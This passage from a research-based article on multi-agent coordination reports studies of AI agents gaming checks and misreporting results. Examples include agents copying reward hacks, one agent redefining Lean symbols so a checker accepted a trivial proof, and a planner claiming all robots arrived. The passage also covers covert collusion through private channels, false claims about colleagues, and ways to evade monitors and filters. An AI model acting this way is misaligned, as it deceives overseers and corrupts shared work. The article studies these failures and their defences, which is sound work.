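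On the next move, the path planner returned no route for the leader. The planner represents a formation as an enlarged footprint around the leader rather than by the group's exact shape, so the log doesn't show whether a proper column could have got through.

### Reports of success

In another session, the path planner reported "All agents arrived" while robot 0 was still at its starting position. The system had replanned and dropped robot 0 from the list of robots it checked for arrival, so the report was true only of the robots still on the list. The final chat record marked the mission as unsuccessful, which left contradictory reports in the logs.

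Later in the same session, the planner replaced a blocked goal with a free cell. The program that manages formations found a robot 1.97 metres from its required place, outside the 0.5-metre tolerance, and stopped. The program executing the plan detected this only when the step timed out.

Tuzov and colleagues recommend that systems report separately which robots the operator requested, which the plan included, which it skipped and which arrived. An ordinary program can compare these lists if it keeps the original list of requested robots and no later replan can change that list.

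The researchers' measure of completion is also narrow. A visit counts as soon as one position sample falls within 1.5 metres of the target. A delivery counts if the same robot appears in the pickup zone and later in the drop-off zone, whether or not it carried anything. The measure does not record collisions, so these runs don't test the path planner's main guarantee.

The 18 successful runs in the main series can't support an estimate of the success rate, because two of them replaced failed runs. Five of the 18 followed a fixed script without a language model. Both failures came from the largest model on the shorter mission, where only three of the five original runs succeeded. Three out of five is compatible with a true success rate from 23% to 88%. The public archive lacks the recordings of the two replaced runs. All 18 runs also used code with changes not committed to version control,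 so other researchers can't reconstruct exactly what ran.

Only nine or ten robots in each run moved more than half a metre. The fleet was therefore less crowded than its size suggests.

### Requests as formal planning problems

Tuzov and colleagues' model fills in a fixed plan format with four basic actions. Other systems ask a model to write an entire planning problem in PDDL, a formal language that developed from STRIPS, and then give that problem to a classical planner.

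Kawabe and Takano (2026), in *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning*, tested such a system on household tasks for teams of different robots. One agent divides the request into parts, others distribute these among the types of robot, and a third layer writes a PDDL problem for each robot. A planner called Fast Downward solves the problems, and a program validates the plans. If either step fails, models revise the agents' prompts and the system tries again. Its failure rates, and those implied for the previous best system, LaMMA-P from 2025, were:

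| Type of request | LaMMA-P | Kawabe and Takano |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | 7% | 5% |
| Complex | 23% | 16% |
| Vague | 55% | 40% |

The classical planner is the most reliable part of both systems, but how often they fail depends mainly on the request. In the newer system, vague requests failed eight times as often as compound ones. These figures include mistakes in dividing up the work, so they don't measure translation alone.

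*Planetarium* (Zuo, Velez and colleagues, 2025) tests translation alone, by checking whether a generated PDDL problem is equivalent to the correct one. Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the correct problem. In about 70% of cases, a planner could therefore have returned a valid plan for the wrong problem. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a planner still could not detect them.

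Kawabe and Takano's system revises its prompts only when planning or validation fails, so retrying doesn't catch a mistranslated problem that still has a solution. The model also writes the description of what each action requires and changes, so it can make an impossible plan appear valid by leaving out a precondition. A fixed set of action descriptions, written and tested by people, would remove that risk, although the goal could still be wrong.

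When Fast Downward plans for each robot separately, its guarantees apply only to the individual problems. Two plans that work alone may therefore interfere with each other when the robots carry them out together.

### How software fleets divide their work

The largest software fleets on record have translated mathematics into the language of the proof checker Lean. Their builders have described what worked and what they had to change.

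Anthropic's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the agents made some early progress but lost track of the state of the project. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, whose dependency graph showed agents which unproved statements were ready to work on. Prove2Me also stores every statement and its proof in separate files, so agents seldom needed to edit the same file. About 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated text, came from the failed attempts.

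A task graph can contain mistakes that no program will detect. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes one from the project's fourth day. An agent had estimated that a lemma would take days, but another agent read the proof idea and saw that it relied on Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which was expected to take months. Agents also usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false statement, but agents could have spent a long time looking for one.

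*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) reported a second run with 1,000 agents and neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct them. One agent was the lead, with instructions to split the problem and assign the parts, and the other 999 were helpers. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The lead also received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

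This team finished in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output tokens and a proof one-seventh as long. But it had a considerable head start, because the agents received 60 statements to prove, all the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof. They also used a newer model, so the comparison can't show whether a lead and a database coordinate agents better than Prove2Me does.

The database's transactions can keep two agents from claiming the same task, but only if each agent's command checks that the task is free and claims it in a single step. Martin's team left the agents to organize themselves, so the guarantee depended on the commands the agents wrote.

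Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a project with more human direction. Over 24 days, dozens of agents directed by engineers and mathematicians formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published as an interactive map in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that Axiom divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

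Dependencies limit how much adding agents can help, however well a team divides the work. A separate project at Tsinghua University, FormaTheoria, formalized four of the theorems behind the same classification. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that the dependency network for one of these theorems has 30,298 declarations and that its longest chain has 458 levels. If every declaration took equally long and had to wait for those it depends on, any number of agents could be at most about 66 times as fast as one. In practice, working in parallel made FormaTheoria 4.2 times as fast.

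### Locks that agents manage themselves

Teams that write ordinary software have used locks to keep agents from taking the same task. In the compiler project Carlini describes, an agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first claim, and the other agent had to choose another task.

The locks worked as long as there were many separate tasks. Compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and leaving a different random selection to the new compiler each time. The agents then found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

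Lin (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports more serious problems at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Its agents coordinated through a shared file protected by a lock. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the agents used the lock correctly, twenty of them did only as much work as two or three, because most were waiting for it.

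A coordinator that enforced the lock and a time limit could have prevented some of this, but not the waiting, which comes from making every agent use one file. Cursor next tried a form of optimistic control. This was more robust, but with no agent in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks. The company eventually settled on planners that create tasks and workers that carry them out.

### Separate copies and a shared main version

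Most of these teams gave each agent its own copy of the project so that its unfinished work could not disrupt the others. The difficulty then comes in merging the copies.

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Over one week, 30,000 agents, many working at the same time, translated a 500-page algebra textbook into Lean. Their tools let them write only to their own branches. A change could join the main version if it merged without a conflict, the whole project still compiled, and two other agents approved it. One reviewer compared the mathematics with the textbook, and the other checked the code's quality.

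A *merge queue* tested the changes and admitted them to the main version. This gives a modest guarantee, which can be proved in the same way as the guarantee from a coordinator's veto. If the main version compiles at the start, and the queue admits a change only if it compiles together with the current main version, then the main version always compiles, whatever the agents do. The guarantee would fail if the queue tested two changes separately and then admitted both, because one might delete a lemma that the other uses.

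The queue became a bottleneck because it handled one change at a time. Some changes waited so long that they no longer fitted the main version, and the agents had to revise and resubmit them, much as under optimistic concurrency control. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest testing changes in batches and, if a batch fails, dividing it to find the faulty change.

FormaTheoria avoids some of these conflicts by sorting the work in advance. It runs independent tasks in parallel and makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This is safe only if the system correctly identifies those changes.

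Other failures came from the computers. When Martin's team ran 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving every agent its own small virtual machine solved this. Gloeckle and colleagues used eight machines with shared storage. The storage became so slow that copying and compiling sometimes failed, especially when many agents restarted at once, so they added random delays to spread out the restarts.

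The theorems about locks and schedules apply to memory and storage only if the formal model includes those resources. A coordinator could treat memory as a shared resource, for example by limiting how many agents compile at once.

### What the tests let through

A merge queue catches only the faults that its tests detect. Lean's tests are unusually strong because they reject any proof with a gap, but they don't check whether a theorem is useful. In Gloeckle and colleagues' project, agents added a lot of unnecessary material before new instructions led them to clean it up. To keep the work focused, the researchers listed 340 definitions and theorems as targets and had some agents track progress towards them. The fleet completed them all for about $100,000.

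The source material can be wrong too. Axiom found 34 places where its proof had to depart significantly from the published one, the most important involving the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网, a claim in a 1986 proof of that theorem is false, and Axiom worked with two experts to prove a new result that fills the gap. If the agents had only been able to follow the blueprint, the project would have failed at this point even if a coordinator had scheduled every task correctly.

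Tests of ordinary software cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so the database company Cockroach Labs relies heavily on review. *Five months treating bugs like patients* (Storm and Shamim, 2026) describes the company's pipeline, in which agents with different roles sort incoming problems, write plans, review the plans before anyone writes code, and review the code before merging it. In five months, the pipeline handled over a million lines of code, and the company had to reverse only seven changes. That count is encouraging, but it excludes mistakes that nobody has noticed yet or that a later change fixed.

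All of these accounts come from the builders, who mostly describe earlier failures as steps toward a success. Outsiders have sometimes found omissions. For example, critics of Carlini's compiler pointed out that it relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux, according to Gloeckle and colleagues. None of the projects ran the same task with and without its coordination method under otherwise equal conditions, so the accounts show that a method can work but not how much it contributed.

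### An audit of failed runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven systems in which language-model agents work together, mostly on programming, mathematics and general office tasks. Experts first studied 150 of the records and developed a list of 14 types of failure, known as MAST. They agreed closely on how to apply it, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then used the list to label the full collection.

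The table gives each type's share of all the failures found. The last column is an assessment of whether a coordinator could have prevented the failure, and is not part of the audit.

| Category | Failure | Share | Could a coordinator prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating a completed step | 15.7% | Yes, by refusing the repeated step |
| System design | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% | Yes, by ending the run when a fixed condition holds |
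| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% | Partly, for requirements that a program can check |
| System design | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% | Yes, by storing them and supplying them again |
| System design | Disobeying the agent's assigned role | 1.5% | Yes, by limiting the tools available to each role |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% | No |
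| Misalignment between agents | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | No |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | No |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% | Yes, by controlling restarts |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | No, since delivering a message doesn't make an agent use it |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information | 0.9% | No |
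| Verification | Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% | No |
| Verification | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% | Partly, by requiring certain tests |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% | Partly, by requiring certain steps |

On this reading, a coordinator could have prevented about 35% of the failures and some of another 26%. The remaining 39% depend on what an agent understands, says or concludes, which a program can't correct by controlling the order of actions.

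Even the 35% is a generous estimate of the benefit. Refusing a repeated step saves time, but the agent still has to find a better one. A run can also contain several failures, so preventing one may not make the run succeed.

The category names can mislead. Cemri and colleagues class repeated steps as a problem of system design, although it is the model that repeats the steps. Most of the failures they class as misalignment between agents, such as an agent drifting from its task or contradicting its own reasoning, could also happen to an agent working alone.

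The audit has no category for lost updates, stale reads or deadlocks. In most of the seven systems, agents take turns in a conversation, so they have few opportunities to overwrite each other's work. Such opportunities are much more common in fleets like Carlini's, in which 16 agents change the same code at once. A coordinator could therefore probably prevent a larger share of failures in those fleets, but nobody has yet audited their records in the same way.

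## Failures that satisfy every constraint

A coordinator can satisfy every guarantee proved about it and still produce a bad result. A solver minimizes the costs that agents report, even if the reports are false, and a merge queue admits any work that passes its tests, even if the tests are too weak. Some of the resulting failures are honest mistakes, like the misread instructions in the robot logs. Others occur because some agents pursue a different goal from the rest of the fleet.

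### A false cost report

In the three-agent scheduling example, the best assignment is (0,1,0), with a total delay of 0 + 2 = 2 minutes. Suppose agent 1 bears the delays in f12, agent 3 bears those in f23, and agent 2 has no preference between slots. Agent 3 would prefer (1,0,1), which delays it by only 1 minute, so it reports f23(1,0) as 9 instead of 2.

| Assignment | True total | Total with the false report |
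|---|---|---|
| (0,1,0) | 2 | 9 |
| (1,0,1) | 4 | 4 |
| Any other | At least 6 | At least 6 |

The solver now returns (1,0,1). Agent 3's own cost falls from 2 to 1, while the fleet's true cost rises from 2 to 4. Any report above 4 would have had the same effect.

The optimality theorem still holds, because (1,0,1) is the best assignment for the reported costs. The coordinator cannot catch the lie by comparing reported delays with actual ones afterwards, because every delay under (1,0,1) matches its report and the false figure is for an assignment that nobody carried out. To catch it, the coordinator would have to measure the costs itself or occasionally try other assignments.

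### Payments that reward honesty

Economists have a standard remedy, the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, which charges each agent for the costs that its preferences impose on the others. If c_j is the reported cost of agent j, agent i pays

Σ c_j(x\*) − Σ c_j(x\*₋ᵢ),

where both sums leave out agent i. Here x\* is the chosen assignment, and x\*₋ᵢ is the one the solver would choose if it ignored agent i's costs.

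Without agent 3's costs, the solver would only have to minimize f12, which can be as low as 0. If agent 3 is honest, f12 is still 0 and agent 3 pays nothing. If it lies, f12 rises to 3, so it pays 3:

| Agent 3's report of f23(1,0) | Assignment | Own delay | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | (0,1,0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 (false) | (1,0,1) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Agent i's report has no effect on the second sum. The first sum plus agent i's own cost is the fleet's total cost, if the other agents' reports are taken as accurate. Agent i therefore does best when the solver minimizes that total, and the solver does so if agent i reports its true costs.

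*M-DPOP* (Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, 2008) builds these payments into DPOP. The agents solve the whole problem, then solve it again once for each agent, leaving out that agent's costs. To set an agent's payment, the other agents each work out how much its preferences add to their own costs and report the amounts to a bank. The agent itself takes no part in the calculation. The paper proves that no agent can gain by deviating alone, whether it misreports its costs, miscalculates or sends the wrong messages.

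The proof assumes a trusted bank, agents that care about payments, and a single identity for each agent. It also assumes that all the other agents follow the algorithm. Two agents can gain by lying together, despite the payments. Suppose a fleet has to choose between two time slots. Agents 1 and 2 lose one minute each with slot 0, and agent 3 loses five minutes with slot 1, so slot 0 is better. If agents 1 and 2 each report that they would lose 10 minutes with slot 0, the solver chooses slot 1. Neither of them pays anything, because the other's report alone would have outweighed agent 3's. Each saves a minute, but the fleet loses three more minutes in total than it would have with slot 0. One agent posing as two could do the same.

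Payments suit fleets whose agents represent different companies, since each company has money to lose. They can still be expensive. In Petcu and colleagues' meeting-scheduling tests, payments to the bank took up to 35% of the total benefit. In a fleet with one owner, a language model has no money of its own. The operator could describe the payments in its prompt, but no theorem guarantees that the model would then minimize what it pays. Payments also can't correct a cost that an agent misreports by mistake.

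### Measuring collusion

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents collude when they have the chance. Its tasks are distributed constraint optimization problems, which define the fleet's objective exactly, so a program can calculate how far the agents fall short of it. In one task, agents acting for software engineers choose which tickets to work on. The others involve scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospitals. The agents discuss their plans for several rounds and then choose their own actions, without a classical solver.

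In the main test, two agents got a private channel in addition to the one that everyone could read. In one version they had the same cooperative instructions as the others, and in a second version their prompts told them to maximize their joint reward. The researchers compared both with runs without a private channel, using 19 models and ten random seeds. They had two main measures:

- **Coalition advantage** compares *regret*, the extra reward an agent could have earned by changing only its own action. It is the average regret of the other agents minus that of the pair, so a positive number means that the pair did better.
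- **Judge score** is a rating of the conversation by GPT-5.4, from 0 for no evidence of collusion to 5 for clear collusion.

| Effect of the private channel | Cooperative instructions | Told to maximize joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The figure of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence, because even a tiny increase counts and about half the models would show one by chance. With cooperative instructions, the average advantage rose by 0.31 (95% interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the channel may have had no effect on actions. The judge score rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). A follow-up with 50 seeds found a higher advantage for GPT-4.1 mini, but the researchers had picked that model because its effect was large in the first test.

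The rise in judge scores may partly reflect ordinary cooperation. On one of the judge's three scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal. In a message the paper gives as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a poster-copying task and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel.

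When prompts told agents to collude, the effects depended on the agents' roles. In the hospital task, the most powerful coalitions included the agent that distributes supplies. When the prompt told such a coalition to do damage even if it harmed itself, the fleet's regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coalitions told to covertly benefit themselves kept their own regret low and left the fleet's at its normal level, between 0.04 and 0.09, so an operator who watched only the fleet's total performance would have missed them.

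Nakamura and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a language model read the private channel and reported any coalition on the public one. Over 40 paired runs with agents told to collude, this cut the coalition's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. This defence works only if the operator knows about the channel and the model recognizes what the agents are doing.

The second defence, supplying a correct record of the facts, doesn't depend on a model's judgement in the same way. Some agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable all week. When the researchers gave everyone a correct record of that colleague's availability, the number of agents that believed the claim fell from 8 of 40 to none. A coordinator can supply such records for any fact it can observe directly, but not for private preferences like agent 3's costs.

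### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also copy bad behaviour without planning it together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied *reward hacking*, passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The study had 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents from changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and agents were to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code,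 usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. These are the percentages of agents that cheated:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
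|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The high starting rate for GPT-5.6 Luna probably comes from a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that sentence, even with no cheat to copy, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

Susceptibility varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and all 84 of its agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test instead. Most experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, so their exact percentages may not apply to other models.

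Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Most of the cheating neighbours were not planted, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of this gap. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, which suggests that the spread depends heavily on the task.

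Something similar may have happened outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have picked up unwanted behaviour from a message board and shows an OpenAI agent using exploits that other agents had suggested. It cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may therefore have encouraged behaviour that had already begun.

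### Why the theorems still hold

The premises and conclusions of a path or constraint theorem still hold when agents collude or copy one another's cheating. Two robots can agree to claim all the short delivery jobs, and the path planner will still give the whole fleet routes without collisions. In the ticket task, every choice open to a coalition is permitted, even two agents choosing the same ticket, which only lowers the score.

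The proofs about shared files don't exclude cheating either. Vaid's agents worked in private copies, so they couldn't overwrite each other's code. A merge queue that admits only code that passes the visible tests guarantees that the main version passes them, but it also admits cheats that pass. Serializability doesn't help, because it only guarantees a result that the agents could have produced by working one at a time, and later agents would still read the accepted cheats of earlier ones.

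A theorem could rule out these failures only if its formal model included the right objective or a complete test for good work. Someone would still have to write that objective or test correctly.

### Stronger checks on finished work

One remedy, which Vaid suggests, is to accept code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Code that merely returns a memorized answer would then usually fail. But hidden tests also cover only some inputs, and they can contain errors. If a hidden test had the same wrong answer as the visible one, the system would reject every correct solution. Agents therefore need a way to report a faulty test without being penalized.

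The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how a narrow check failed for agents writing proofs in Lean. A filter checked for only four forbidden commands. One agent discovered it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which turned an unproved conjecture into a trivial statement. The resulting proof was valid in Lean but proved the wrong statement, and the checker accepted it because the theorem's text had not changed. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the fleet soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. A stronger checker would compare each symbol's meaning with its meaning in the original file.

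Rejecting a cheat keeps it out of the finished product but doesn't necessarily stop other agents from copying it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. If the reviewer were equally strict with their cheats, it would reject almost all of them, but the fleet would still have wasted the effort.

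A coordinator can also control what agents see. It could leave rejected work out of the shared record, although Vaid did not test this, or delay acceptance until other agents have had time to object. After reading a warning from an honest teammate, 82% of agents cheated if the record labeled a cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it didn't. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

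### Outvoting faulty agents

Another classical approach is to let agents be wrong and design the group's decision to tolerate them. In this theory, a *Byzantine* agent is one that may do anything, including sending different messages to different agents. The honest agents must still agree. In the standard setting, with N agents of which B are Byzantine, an algorithm that guarantees exact agreement exists if and only if

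N ≥ 3B + 1.

Fewer than a third of the agents can therefore be faulty.

A three-agent example shows why agreement can't be guaranteed when a third of the agents are dishonest. Suppose agent 1 announces a time slot. The honest agents must all choose the same slot, and if agent 1 is honest, it must be the slot agent 1 announced. Agent 2 hears "slot 0" from agent 1, but agent 3 says it heard "slot 1". Agent 3 may be lying, so agent 2 has to choose slot 0. But agent 1 may instead have told them different things. In that case agent 3 is honest, reasons the same way and chooses slot 1, so two honest agents disagree. Digital signatures would remove this particular problem, because agent 3 could not forge a signed message from agent 1.

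The theorem guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, and language models don't necessarily follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on one of their starting numbers. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Most failed runs ended without agreement rather than with agreement on a wrong number. Merely mentioning that some agents might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

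These are small models, and newer ones would probably do better. In the AgentsNet experiments, stronger models almost always reached consensus, though they only had to choose between 0 and 1.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used part of a classical algorithm to filter what the models saw. Fifteen honest agents had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 while faulty agents tried to prevent agreement. An ordinary program sorted the proposals each agent received and removed the B lowest and the B highest before passing the rest to the model, where B is the maximum number of faulty proposals. Any number that remains must therefore lie between two honest proposals. For example, if B is 2 and the proposals are 0, 20, 22, 23, 24, 26 and 50, the filter leaves 22, 23 and 24.

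With 15 honest agents, the theorem allows up to seven faulty ones. These are the percentages of runs that reached agreement with two and four, in ten runs per setting. Temperature controls how random a model's output is:

| Temperature | Two faulty, no filter | Two faulty, filter | Four faulty, no filter | Four faulty, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
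| 0.7 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

The filter made a large difference, but the classical guarantee still did not apply, because the algorithm also specifies how to calculate the next proposal from the filtered numbers, and here the model, Llama 3.2 3B, chose it. That probably explains the one failure with the filter. The guarantee would require an ordinary program to do this calculation too, with the model supplying only its starting value.

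The faulty agents were also easy to filter out because they were prompted to push towards the extremes and were not told about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

A fleet with a trusted coordinator can avoid much of this difficulty. The coordinator can collect all the numbers and announce the median, so honest agents can't disagree about the result. The median lies within the range of honest values as long as fewer than half the agents are faulty. That may be enough for a time slot or a sensor reading, but it doesn't help with private costs like agent 3's, because no other agent can report them independently.

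### Agents that fail together

Byzantine agreement works however closely the faulty agents coordinate, as long as there are not too many of them. With language models, there may be too many, because agents built on the same model can make the same error. Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of making an error, and the fleet can tolerate three faulty agents. If the errors are independent, the chance of four or more is about 1.3%. If the agents are copies of one model that always make the same error together, the chance is 10%, the same as the chance that a single agent makes an error.

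Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote may account for some of that difference. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote can't be used to identify which one.

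Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have equally variable errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more such models could never bring the total above 1.3.

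Choosing better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Models with shared characteristics also agreed more often, but so did some with no publicly known connection. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

Tests that add faults to agents can miss this problem. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) simulated faulty agents by inserting advertisements and changing numbers in normal answers, and simulated faulty evaluators that gave those answers full marks. Such a test can show whether a voting rule tolerates a given number of faults, but not how often most of the agents will get the same difficult question wrong.

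The number of faulty agents can also grow during a run. Each of Vaid's networks of 256 agents started with one planted cheater. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, an average of about 58 agents were cheating by the end of the first problem. That is 23% of the network, which is below the limit of one third but far more than a filter set to tolerate one faulty agent could handle.
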